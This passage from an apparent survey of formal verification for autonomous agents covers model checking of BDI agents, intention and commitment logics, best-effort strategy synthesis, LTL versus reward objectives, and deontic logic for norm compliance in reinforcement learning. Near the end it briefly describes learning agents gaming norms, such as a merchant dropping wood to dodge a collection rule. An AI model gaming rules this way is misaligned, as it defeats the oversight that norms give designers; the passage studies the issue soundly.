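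A list of percepts is not enough to check a rule with a numerical limit. Aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from people, vehicles and structures, but the Executive's ordinary environment contained only alerts, not distances. Webster and colleagues therefore built a second environment with positions, headings and speeds, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. They checked □¬B separation_unsafe, which means that the agent never believes separation is unsafe. The agent acquires this belief exactly when the distance is below 500 feet. AJPF varied the detection sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the property held at every range tested.

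They then compared this environment with a detailed flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in their environment but 820 feet in the simulator, partly because aircraft in their environment turned instantly. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the distance in their environment to 929 feet. That was still 109 feet more than in the simulator, so aircraft that stay 500 feet apart in their environment may come closer than that in the simulator.

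Adding physical detail also narrows what the check covers. In the simpler environment, AJPF tries both "intruder" and "no intruder" whenever the agent asks. In the detailed one, the agent meets only the situations that the modelled flight paths produce, so some of its plans may never run. Webster and colleagues suggest using several environments with different amounts of detail.

### Choosing which rule to break

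Webster and colleagues point out that a pilot's safest option is sometimes to break a rule. Writing a separate property for each rule doesn't determine which rule to break when they conflict. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016) address this problem in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*. They assume that an agent's ordinary plans are acceptable, so it needs ethical reasoning only when those plans fail or don't apply.

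The designer ranks ethical principles by seriousness, with ties allowed, and writes rules that state which actions violate which principle in a given context. The agent compares its available plans by the violations they would involve. Suppose the ranking puts harm to people above harm to animals, and harm to animals above damage to property. An agent flying an aircraft that has lost its engine would then land on a row of parked cars rather than in a field of walkers or a field of cows.

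AJPF verified that such an agent, built in an extended version of Gwendolen, chooses the most ethical plan available according to its beliefs. The agent can choose a plan that violates a principle only if every alternative involves something ranked at least as bad.

This check shows that the agent follows its ranking, whatever that ranking is. An agent whose designer ranked parked cars above walkers could also pass. Even a sensible ranking can give odd results, because when seriousness comes first, no amount of property damage outweighs harm to one cow.

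### Agents without readable beliefs

The method works with more than one language and tool. AJPF's toolkit supports several BDI languages. Other researchers have built a program model checker for GOAL and translated programs in Brahms, another agent language, so that Spin can check them. Proofs about an agent's beliefs are still part of current designs, such as the 2026 architecture for robots in hazardous environments mentioned earlier.

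All of this work requires a decision-maker whose beliefs and plans a program can read. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such beliefs or plans. It also has far too many possible inputs to test one by one, since even a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values.

A network can still supply percepts to a BDI agent. If it reports only "human" or "no human", AJPF can try both answers at every point, so the proof covers the agent's decisions whether or not the network is right. This doesn't work when the network itself makes the decision. Someone could instead check a BDI program written to imitate the network, but the result would again apply only to a hand-made model.

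Learning causes a similar difficulty for BDI agents themselves, because AJPF can't have checked a plan that the agent acquires afterward. Dennis and colleagues list this as a problem for further work, and want to guarantee that an agent stays within certain bounds whatever new plans it learns or receives.

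## What makes a choice rational

So far, "rational" has only meant that software chooses based on beliefs, goals and plans that people can inspect. Such software can still choose badly, for example by waiting all day at a door it knows will never open. The first of two stricter standards requires the agent to stay committed to what it has decided for as long as it has reason to. The second requires it not to waste chances to reach its goal.

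### Commitment to an intention

An agent needs to reconsider its intentions often enough to abandon those it can't achieve, but not so often that it finishes very little. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) describe an agent's commitment to a goal by stating when the agent may drop it. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, and a 1994 review page titled *Cohen and Levesque* lists seven properties they wanted a theory of intention to have. For example, an agent doesn't adopt conflicting intentions, tends to try again if an attempt fails, and need not intend every side effect it expects.

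"Intention Is Choice with Commitment" centers on the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal φ if it wants φ to become true, believes that φ is not yet true, and will not drop the goal until it believes that φ has been achieved or never will be. An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of performing that action while believing that it is about to do so. The belief condition excludes accidents, so a robot that opens a door by rolling into it has not carried out an intention to open the door.

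*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goals, and defines three types of commitment. The table adapts these definitions to LTL for a robot that intends to get inside a building. B, G and I stand for belief, goal and intention, and W is the weak until operator.

| Commitment | Formula | The robot keeps the intention until |
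|---|---|---|
| blind | □(I inside → (I inside W B inside)) | it believes it is inside |
| single-minded | □(I inside → (I inside W (B inside ∨ ¬B can_enter))) | it believes it is inside, or no longer believes it can get in |
| open-minded | □(I inside → (I inside W (B inside ∨ ¬G inside))) | it believes it is inside, or no longer has the goal |

Suppose rubble permanently blocks every entrance at position 5, and the robot's scanner shows this at position 8. The single-minded robot must keep its intention until position 8, because the formula depends on the robot's beliefs, not on whether it can get in. If the scanner were broken, the robot could keep trying forever and still comply. The blind robot has to keep trying even after position 8, unless it comes to believe falsely that it is inside. The open-minded robot may stop whenever it gives up the goal, even before the rubble falls.

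Now suppose there is no rubble, but an operator cancels the task at position 3. An open-minded robot can give up the goal and then the intention. A single-minded robot has to carry on, since it still believes it can get in. Single-minded commitment is therefore a poor specification for a robot that people must be able to call off. Cohen and Levesque also describe a "relativized" commitment, which the agent may drop when it believes some stated condition holds, such as the operator having withdrawn the request.

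Open-minded commitment has the opposite weakness. Its formula doesn't restrict when the robot may give up a goal, so a robot that abandons its goals at random also complies. Rao and Georgeff don't cover how an agent forms and reconsiders its intentions, which they leave to other work.

The three formulas specify when the robot may drop its intention, but none requires it to. Rao and Georgeff use separate axioms for that requirement. An agent intends only what it has as a goal, and has as goals only what it believes it can achieve, so a robot that stops believing it can get in has to drop the intention. Another axiom rules out procrastination by requiring every intention to end eventually.

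These axioms don't fit well with blind commitment. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded, because it may stop only when it believes this and it isn't allowed to continue forever. If the entrances are blocked, that belief is false, so a blindly committed robot with accurate beliefs can't satisfy the axioms. A specification that combined the axioms, blind commitment and accurate beliefs could be met only where the goal never becomes impossible.

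### Where the originals use branching time

The belief "can_enter" in the table stands for something that LTL can't express. Rao and Georgeff write it as BEL(optional ◇inside), which means the agent believes some path from the present leads inside. Their "optional" and "inevitable" correspond to the operators E and A of branching-time logic. In LTL, the programmer has to define "can_enter" as an atomic belief and make sure the agent updates it correctly. In the full definitions, the agent also keeps its intention on every path. LTL needs no extra operator for this, because a system complies only if all its traces do.

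Their model distinguishes two reasons an agent may face several possible futures. If a robot can go to either of two doors, the model has one world with two branches. If the robot doesn't know whether a door is locked, the model has two worlds, one with the door locked and one with it unlocked. Cohen and Levesque instead treat each possible world as a single sequence of events.

This difference affects which goals an agent must have. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, as Rao and Georgeff describe it, everything an agent believes is also one of its goals, including facts it can't change. In the branching version, someone can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that pain always comes with it, without intending the pain.

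The two theories also treat doubt differently. Suppose the robot becomes unsure whether any entrance is open. It no longer believes that it can get in, so Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent may give up. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition it has to continue, since it doesn't yet believe that it will never get in. Their definition seems better for a rescue robot, which will often be unsure.

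Coherence over time is still a limited standard. Rao and Georgeff point out that their basic results about commitment don't use the axiom linking intentions to actions, so the results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and doesn't lose relevant beliefs as it acts. If its beliefs are also true, it will succeed. None of these results requires the agent to choose a sensible way to reach its goal.

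### Winning, dominant and best-effort strategies

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, assess an agent's whole strategy by comparing it with other strategies the agent could use. The environment also has strategies, which determine its next move from the agent's moves so far. An agent strategy and an environment strategy together produce a single trace, which either satisfies the goal φ or doesn't.

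An environment assumption E is an LTL formula that restricts which environments the agent has to consider. An environment is permitted if its strategy makes E true whatever the agent does, and at least one permitted environment must exist.

One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every permitted environment that the other succeeds against. It strictly dominates the other if it also succeeds against at least one more. Three kinds of strategy follow from this:

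| Strategy | Definition | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| winning | it succeeds against every permitted environment | no |
| dominant | it dominates every other strategy | no |
| best-effort | no other strategy strictly dominates it | yes |

Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so an agent that follows a best-effort strategy will succeed whenever success can be guaranteed.

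### Two doors

Suppose a robot is outside a building with two doors, and its goal is ◇inside. At each step it chooses which door to stand at, and then the environment chooses whether to open door A. The robot gets inside if it is standing at a door that opens. The environment assumption has three parts:

- □¬open_B: door B is sealed.
- □(bell → ○open_A): if a bell rings, door A opens at the next step.
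- □(siren → ○□¬open_A): after a siren, door A never opens again.

The robot has no winning strategy, because the environment may never open door A. Always standing at B is still irrational, because it fails against every permitted environment, while always standing at A succeeds whenever door A opens. Always standing at A therefore strictly dominates always standing at B.

Aminof and colleagues also give a test that works one history at a time. A history is winning if the agent can still guarantee success from there, losing if success is no longer possible, and pending otherwise. A strategy is best-effort exactly when, after every history it can lead to, following it gives the best value still available.

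| History, with the robot still outside | Value | What best effort requires |
|---|---|---|
| the bell has just rung | winning | stand at A at the next step |
| no siren so far, and no bell just now | pending | follow a strategy that could still get the robot inside |
| the siren has sounded | losing | nothing |

A robot that ignores the bell and stands at B misses a guaranteed entry. Door A might open again later, but this isn't guaranteed, so the robot fails the test.

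When a history is pending, we have to look at the rest of the strategy as well as the current step. While the robot waits at B, each history remains pending because the robot could still move to A and find it open. But a strategy of always waiting at B fails against every permitted environment. The strategy is irrational because its value is losing while the history's value is pending.

If door A could open only at the first step, standing there at that step would be the only way to keep success possible. That strategy would be dominant but not winning. The original example has no dominant strategy, because standing at either door leaves success possible.

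### How much delay best effort allows

The robot may wait at B for an hour and still satisfy best effort, provided that it goes to A when the bell rings and moves there for good after the hour. This holds even if door A opens and shuts twenty times in that hour without a bell. The definition allows the delay because one permitted environment opens door A only for robots that have first spent an hour at B. In that environment, the robot that waits succeeds and a robot that always stands at A fails, so neither strategy dominates the other.

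Few people would take that environment seriously. If the door's behaviour didn't depend on where the robot stands, always standing at A would strictly dominate any strategy that sometimes waits at B. But no LTL assumption can express this independence. Any sequence of openings that the assumption allows could come from a door that opens independently of the robot, so showing a dependence requires comparing two traces in which the door behaves differently because the robot did. LTL can't express that comparison because each formula is evaluated on one trace at a time.

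A deadline also helps only a little, because a best-effort strategy can waste earlier chances as long as it doesn't lose the last one. If the robot must be inside within ten steps, it may still spend nine of them at B, unless the bell rings.

### Excuses for failure

In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) use best effort to decide whether an agent has an excuse when it fails. They call an agent passively responsible for an outcome if a different strategy would have prevented it against the same environment. The responsibility is inexcusable if such a strategy also dominates the one the agent used.

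Suppose the building has a third door, C, which may also open. The robot always stands at A, and only C opens. It could have got in by standing at C, so it is passively responsible for staying outside. But it has an excuse, because going to C might have meant missing an opening at A. A robot that always stands at B while A opens does not have this excuse.

This test is stricter than asking only whether an agent chose something it believed was bad, because a robot that wastes its chances can be at fault even if it has no beliefs about its alternatives. But it depends on the environment assumption. If the designer left out the fact that B is sealed, always standing at B would pass.

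### Computing a strategy from a formula

Model checking checks an existing agent against a formula, while reactive synthesis starts with the formula and computes a strategy that satisfies it against every permitted environment, or reports that none exists. A synthesis tool treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. It turns the formula into an automaton, and each pair of moves takes the automaton to its next state. The agent wins if the automaton accepts the resulting trace. The tool then finds the states from which the agent can force a win, and an action for each.

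Synthesis needs a deterministic automaton because an agent in a game has to act before it knows what will happen. The model checker's automaton could be nondeterministic, with the right transition depending on later events. Since deterministic Büchi automata can't express every LTL formula, Aminof and colleagues use a parity automaton, which assigns each state a number and accepts a run if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even.

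The size of a formula's parity automaton can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. If p(n) were n, a formula of length 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of length 6 about 18 billion billion. These are worst cases, and many formulas have much smaller automata.

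Ordinary synthesis returns nothing for the two doors, since no strategy guarantees entry. Best-effort synthesis always returns a strategy. After any history, the agent can follow one of three rules:

1. If the history is winning, follow a strategy that guarantees success.
2. If it is pending, pick a possible future in which the goal comes true and act accordingly. Keep to this plan while the environment's moves fit it, and apply the rules again if they don't.
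3. If it is losing, do anything.

A strategy that follows these rules gets the best available value after every history, so it is best-effort. The second rule requires the agent to keep to its plan because an agent that changed plans at every step could put off success forever.

Aminof and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that solves several games on the same graph. It solves one game to find the states from which the agent can force success, and another to find those from which the environment can still keep its assumption. It then limits the environment to moves that keep the assumption and finds the states from which the two sides could reach the goal together. Aminof and colleagues prove that best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis.

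Working tools have produced encouraging results for LTLf, which needs only ordinary finite automata. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu compared three implementations and found that the fastest outperformed leading tools that look only for winning strategies. In *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023), they consider a robot that builds an arch from blocks while a person can move the blocks after each of its actions. The robot has no winning strategy, because the person can always take the arch apart, but it can still build the arch if the person helps or makes a mistake. They report that computing a best-effort strategy in such domains takes only slightly longer than looking for a winning one.

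### Keeping the assumption out of the goal

Engineers often handle an assumption by checking "assumption → goal", as with the fairness assumptions described earlier. This also works for winning strategies, but it can fail for best-effort strategies.

Aminof and colleagues illustrate the failure with C-3PO, the droid from *Star Wars*, which has to load boxes onto a ship. Its goal is to avoid being dismantled until someone rescues it. The environment assumption consists of the port's rules. Under one of them, a droid that stops loading while boxes are waiting will be dismantled at the next step. A best-effort strategy under this assumption keeps loading.

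Now suppose the goal is "if the port follows its rules, I am not dismantled before I am rescued". The droid can also satisfy this formula if the port breaks its rules. In one environment, the droid is spared if it does nothing at the first step but dismantled if it starts loading, because the ship has to leave before the loading is finished. Only doing nothing satisfies the new goal there. A strategy that starts by loading therefore can't dominate one that starts by doing nothing, and some best-effort strategies for the new goal get the droid dismantled whenever the port follows its rules.

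### Tiers of goals

Once the siren has sounded, best effort allows the robot by the two doors to do anything, including driving into a wall. The goal, ◇inside, is already false, and every way of failing it counts the same.

De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, extend best effort to a series of increasingly demanding LTLf goals. Every trace that satisfies a higher tier must also satisfy all the lower ones. For example:

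- φ₁ = ◇base: the robot returns to base.
- φ₂ = ◇base ∧ ◇inside: the robot returns to base and also gets inside the building at some point.

At every moment, an adaptive strategy guarantees as many tiers as possible and keeps as many of the others achievable as it can. After the siren, the robot can no longer achieve φ₂, but it must still return to base if it can. If the bell lets the robot guarantee φ₂, it must do so. Such strategies always exist, and the computation needed to find one grows only quadratically with the number of tiers.

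An adaptive strategy puts what it can guarantee ahead of what is only possible. Suppose the robot has just enough battery to return to base now, or it can wait another minute at door A and risk not making it back. Under an adaptive strategy, it returns to base even if the door is very likely to open. The designer might prefer that it wait, but can't use a list of tiers to specify how likely success must be to justify risking the return.

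### LTL goals and reward functions

Best effort doesn't use probabilities. Suppose door A opens on 1% of days and door C on 99%, and the robot can stand at only one of them each day. Always standing at A is best-effort because it succeeds in some permitted environments where standing at C fails. Aminof and colleagues assume no information about how likely the environment's moves are or how useful the agent's actions are.

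Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, usually has a different kind of objective. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, meaning the current state, the action and the next state. The agent tries to maximise its expected total, with later rewards discounted:

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here π is the agent's policy (its strategy), Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that is at least 0 and less than 1. A designer can reward a late report less than a prompt one and penalize a missing report, whereas an LTL specification only separates traces that pass from traces that fail.

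*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including both of these. It scores a policy on an LTL formula by the probability that the policy's trace satisfies the formula. This score accounts for probability, so a robot at the doors would choose C, but it still treats all failures alike. In the paper, one way of specifying objectives can express another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. The paper considers only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone.

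They find that LTL can express tasks that some reward-based methods cannot, and the reverse. A few small examples show why.

#### An order of actions

Suppose a robot is always in the same state and at each step either takes a photograph or transmits. Subramani and colleagues allow formulas to refer to actions, so the goal can be photograph ∧ ○transmit, which requires the robot to photograph first and transmit next. If the robot photographs with probability p at each step, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is 1/4 when p = 1/2, and 0 when the robot always photographs or always transmits.

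No Markov reward gives this ranking. If photographing earns a reward of a and transmitting earns b, the expected total is (pa + (1 − p)b)/(1 − γ). This always lies between the totals for the two fixed choices, so it can't be higher than both.

This gap is easy to close. If the state also recorded what the robot had just done, a Markov reward function could reward the right order. A reward machine does something similar by adding a small automaton that tracks the history and changes the rewards.

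#### A rule with no exceptions

Now suppose the robot carries a stretcher, and the goal is □hold. At each step the robot drops the stretcher with some fixed probability, and if the stretcher falls, the robot picks it up before the next step. The table compares the LTL goal with a reward of 1 for each step without a drop, discounted by γ = 0.99.

| Probability of a drop at each step | Probability that □hold is true | Expected total reward |
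|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 99.9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |

A robot with any fixed chance of dropping the stretcher at each step will almost certainly drop it eventually, so a careful robot and a clumsy one rank equally under the LTL goal of never dropping it. No discounted reward can reproduce this ranking, because it would have to give the same total to every robot that might drop the stretcher and a higher total to one that never does. A small change in the drop probability changes the discounted total only slightly, so as that probability approaches zero, the total approaches that of the perfect robot. If all the imperfect robots have the same total, the perfect one must have it too. A reward machine with discounting has the same limitation.

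Never dropping the stretcher is still best under both objectives. Subramani and colleagues nevertheless compare whole rankings of policies, because training often fails to find the best policy, and a ranking of imperfect ones can then guide learning. In this example, the reward ranks dropping the stretcher once in a thousand steps above dropping it in nine steps out of ten, but the LTL goal does not.

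#### A value between success and failure

Rewards can also express rankings that LTL can't. Suppose the robot has three actions with rewards of 0, r and 1, where r is between 0 and 1. Always choosing the middle action is then as good as choosing the best action with probability r and the worst otherwise, so each value of r gives a different ranking. Each LTL formula is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many formulas. There are uncountably many values of r, so LTL can't express all of these rankings.

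Subramani and colleagues conclude that no method they studied is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques, and they advise practitioners to choose a method that suits the task. A pass-or-fail goal seems reasonable for a rule such as □¬collision if a single violation is unacceptable. It works less well for the rescue robot's reports, because missing one survivor in a thousand is far better than missing them all.

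## Why an obligation differs from a statement of what will happen

As in the earlier examples, an LTL formula such as □(found → ◇reported) can describe the traces on which the robot complies with its obligation to report. We might instead want a formula that is true exactly when the robot is obliged to report, whether or not it ever does. We need this second kind of formula for rules about obligations themselves, such as "anyone who has failed in a duty to report must tell the operator why".

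Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the first use implicit representation and the second explicit representation. They conclude that LTL can be used for implicit representation, within limits, but not for explicit representation.

### Reading □ as "ought"

The operator □ can't express "ought", even though a standing duty applies at every moment, because □p implies p, whereas an obligation doesn't imply that anyone fulfils it. If □¬collision meant that the robot ought never to collide with anything, a robot that hit a wall at position 5 would have had no such duty at any position up to 5, because □¬collision is false at all of them.

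Suppose a robot's duty never to collide is written as □¬collision, and the robot then hits a wall. If we keep the formula and also record the collision, we get □¬collision ∧ collision, which no trace satisfies. In classical logic a contradiction implies every formula, so it would follow both that the robot ought to stop and call for help and that it ought to hit the wall again. The specification would therefore give no guidance after a breach.

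Negation also causes problems if □p is used to express an obligation. The formula ¬□p is equivalent to ◇¬p, so "the robot has no duty to keep its lights on" would mean that its lights will be off at some point.

A similar problem arose in the first formal system of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which Mally presented in 1926. The system implied that something is obligatory if and only if it is the case, which almost all later deontic logicians have found unacceptable (Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari, *Mally's Deontic Logic*, 2026).

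Using a more complicated formula than □ wouldn't help, according to a proof by Neufeld and colleagues. Suppose an LTL formula O(p, q) meant "p is obligatory when q holds" and was true on exactly the traces that comply with this obligation. Then O(p, q) is true on any trace that complies. The negation, ¬O(p, q), should mean that p is not obligatory when q holds. This is a permission, and nobody can violate a permission, so the same trace also complies with ¬O(p, q). If truth matches compliance for ¬O(p, q) too, then both O(p, q) and its negation are true on the trace, which is a contradiction.

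The proof depends on truth matching compliance for permissions as well as obligations. If only obligations had to match, □(q → p) could express an obligation. But its negation means that the trace contains a breach, so there would still be no formula for "p is not obligatory".

### Duties that arise from a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when someone has violated another obligation. One example is the duty to pay a fine for an overdue library book. Such rules are common in law and morality because people often fail in their duties, and what they do next matters.

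Standard Deontic Logic (SDL) avoids the problem with □ by evaluating obligations in ideal worlds. The formula O p, read as "p is obligatory", is true if p holds in every ideal world. The actual world may not be ideal, so O p doesn't imply p. Under SDL's axiom D, O p and O ¬p can't both be true.

SDL still has difficulty with a case that Roderick Chisholm described in 1963. The sentences below follow the version in Claßen and Delgrande's *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*.

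| Sentence | Formula in SDL |
|---|---|
| You ought to help your neighbour. | O help |
| If you help, you should tell them. | O(help → tell) |
| If you don't help, you shouldn't tell them. | ¬help → O¬tell |
| You don't help. | ¬help |

The first two formulas imply O tell, because you help, and therefore tell, in every ideal world. The last two imply O¬tell. Together, these two obligations contradict axiom D, although the English sentences seem consistent.

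Rewriting the conditionals doesn't solve the problem. If the second sentence becomes help → O tell, it follows from ¬help alone. If the third sentence becomes O(¬help → ¬tell), it follows from O help alone. Either way, one of the four sentences is redundant, though in English each seems to make a separate claim. Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction but leaves you obliged both to tell and not to tell. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out, one such conflict in SDL without D implies that everything is both obligatory and forbidden.

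The "gentle murder" case, which Forrester published in 1984, has only two rules: you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. Suppose someone kills. By the second rule, they ought to kill gently. Killing gently entails killing, so in standard deontic logic (SDL) they ought to kill, which contradicts the first rule.

One common remedy is to treat "if you don't help, you shouldn't tell" as a single conditional obligation and rank worlds from better to worse. In the best worlds, you help and say you are coming. Among the worlds where you don't help, those where you stay silent rank above those where you say you are coming. The best worlds in this second group determine what you ought to do if you won't help. Claßen and Delgrande add that you tell your neighbour before you go, so the duty to tell depends on what you are going to do later. They extend their conditionals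 to cover actions an agent has committed to.

An LTL specification doesn't rank traces, because a trace either satisfies it or doesn't. Neufeld and colleagues show what this means for gentle murder. If we require full compliance, the specification is □¬kill ∧ □(kill → gentle). This is equivalent to □¬kill, since the second part never applies if nobody kills. It therefore doesn't distinguish a gentle killer from a brutal one. If we accept weak compliance, in which an agent may break a duty as long as it fulfils the duty that arises from the breach, the specification is □(kill → gentle). This no longer bans killing, so it treats a gentle killer the same as someone who never kills.

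### The Privacy Act

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that LTL might be unsuitable for representing real-life norms. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, based on Australian privacy law, with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
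3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the earlier breach of collecting it, but doesn't mean the company was ever permitted to collect it. The company therefore had no right to collect medical information either, and nothing excuses that breach. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

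His argument has five steps:

1. A formal version of the Act must include permissions, because section 3 depends on one.
2. A standing prohibition of p is □¬p.
3. A permission is the absence of a prohibition, so "p is permitted" is ¬□¬p, which is equivalent to ◇p.
4. Translated in this way, the Act becomes four formulas, and the company's trace satisfies all of them.
5. The company nevertheless broke the law, so the translation fails.

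These are the four formulas, with words in place of his letters:

| Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed) | without an order, don't collect personal information, or else destroy it |
| N2: order → ◇personal | an order permits collecting personal information |
| N3: □¬personal → □¬medical | if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information |
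| N4: ◇personal → ◇medical | if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information |

Governatori introduced the operator ⊗ for duties that compensate for a breach, because the direct translation of the breach, □¬personal ∧ personal, is a contradiction. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is equivalent to □φ ∨ ◇(¬φ ∧ ◇ψ), so either φ always holds, or it fails at some moment and ψ holds then or later.

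Suppose the company collects both kinds of information at position 1 and destroys the personal information at position 2. N1 is true at the start because the destruction follows the breach. N2 is true because there is no order. N3 is true because the company collects personal information, which makes □¬personal false. N4 is true because the company collects both kinds. All four formulas are also true at every later position.

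In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) agree that the company broke the law, but they reject step 3 and the reading of "obligatory" as "always true" that it relies on. The formulas go wrong because "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". N2 is false if someone obtains a court order and then decides not to collect anything. N4 is false if someone with an order collects personal information but never any medical information. N3 stops restricting medical information as soon as someone is going to collect personal information.

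They instead sort traces directly by what happens on them:

| Type of trace | Formula |
|---|---|
| fully compliant | □(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| weakly compliant | ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroyed) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical) |
| violating | ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroyed))) |

Every trace satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The company's trace is violating because the company collects medical information at position 1 without an order. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would also set a deadline for the destruction, and that "not read until destroyed" would be more accurate than "destroyed".

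The reply refutes the claim that LTL can't separate lawful traces from unlawful ones in this example. Governatori had conceded that his argument concerned one formalisation, and that someone could start from the lawful traces and derive formulas from them. He considered this useless because people would first have to work out which norms apply and when.

Section 3 refers to a permission, but Alechina and colleagues refer only to a court order in their formulas, because they had already worked out that under this Act one always accompanies the other. If parliament later allowed hospitals to collect personal information without an order, Section 3 would let them collect medical information too, without any change to its wording, but someone would have to rewrite all three formulas. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) warns that translating norms into LTL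 by hand invites human error.

However, Governatori's claim that checking a system against such formulas would always succeed, and so be uninformative, is true only if the formulas come from the system itself. Alechina and colleagues derived theirs from the Act, so a model checker could use them to find breaches in any company's procedures. Governatori also acknowledges that the same paradox arises in SDL, so it isn't a weakness specific to temporal logic.

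### The Merchant game

Neufeld and colleagues automated much of the legal reasoning. The user writes the norms in Defeasible Deontic Logic, in which rules can have exceptions and priorities. For every combination of state labels, an algorithm uses a theorem prover to work out what is obligatory and whether the state fulfils it. The algorithm then lists the combinations that break a norm and produces an LTL formula that keeps the agent out of them. With n labels there are 2ⁿ combinations, but they are checked only once, before training. A second algorithm handles rules about actions by describing each action through the labels before and after it.

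The test case was a game in which a merchant crosses a forest, collects wood and ore, and takes them to market. Bandits attack in some areas, and the merchant can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by handing over its goods. The merchant learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for collecting and delivering goods. The baseline was an earlier "normative supervisor", which uses a theorem prover to filter out forbidden actions while the agent runs.

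The first set of norms protects the forest by letting the merchant pick up wood only if it has none. The algorithms produced a formula equivalent to this one:

□((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬○at_collected)

The best path under this formula matched the supervisor's. A stricter version also counted felling a tree as deforestation, which added the rule □((at_tree ∧ has_wood) → ¬○at_wood). The paths matched again, but the new rule forbids too much. A merchant carrying wood could not step from a tree into a neighboring cell that already had wood in it, because the labels would change just as if the merchant had felled the tree.

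The second set of norms is a contrary-to-duty case. The merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must negotiate. Full compliance gave □¬at_danger. On this map the merchant can't get far without crossing a dangerous area, so it could not leave its home area. For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues removed the first duty, which gave:

□(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ ○empty))

The merchant now has to hand over its goods whenever it is in danger, but it doesn't have to stay out of danger. The best path went through both dangerous areas, although the merchant could have avoided one of them. The supervisor produced the intended behaviour.

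Neufeld and colleagues picked the best compliant paths by hand because the tool for enforcing the formulas was still in development. The LTL results therefore concern what the formulas allow, not what an agent learned under them. This doesn't weaken the pacifist result much, since no training method could make □¬at_danger compatible with leaving home.

Ranking the goal of full compliance above weak compliance would not fix the problem either. Once the merchant has had to enter one dangerous area, it can no longer achieve full compliance, and weak compliance allows it to enter the second area too.

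### Penalties for violations

If each entry into danger carries a penalty, the merchant incurs another penalty for entering a second time. Later work takes this approach by adapting the "restraining bolt" from *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018). There, an authority imposes LTLf or LDLf specifications on a learning agent, which learns to conform as far as possible. The specifications may refer to different features of the world from those the agent uses.

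In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) changed the method so that the agent minimises penalties for violations instead of maximising rewards for compliance. They report that the revised method handles contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties with a temporal element. The formulas only identify violations, and the size of the penalty determines how much each one matters.

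Choosing those numbers took trial and error, and changing the norms meant retraining the agent. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), treats each norm as a separate objective, so an algorithm can choose the weights and designers can prioritise some norms over others. It also provides formal guarantees about minimising violations.

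A low count of violations can be misleading because an agent may learn to game the norms, which Alcaraz (2026) describes as "norm avoidance" in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. For example, a merchant that may pick up wood only when it has none could put its wood down before picking up each new piece and come back for the pile later.

### A temporal logic with obligations in it

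Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, represent obligations explicitly in a logic called DeoTEL. Besides ordinary facts, a state can contain O p (p is obligatory) and F p (p is forbidden). P p means that there is explicit evidence that p is not forbidden. A state can contain both F kill and kill because the prohibition and the fact are separate entries, and this counts as a violation rather than a contradiction.

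DeoTEL also allows conclusions by default, which hold unless something overrides them. The Privacy Act's rules on collecting information could then take this form, where "no P" means that nothing establishes the permission:

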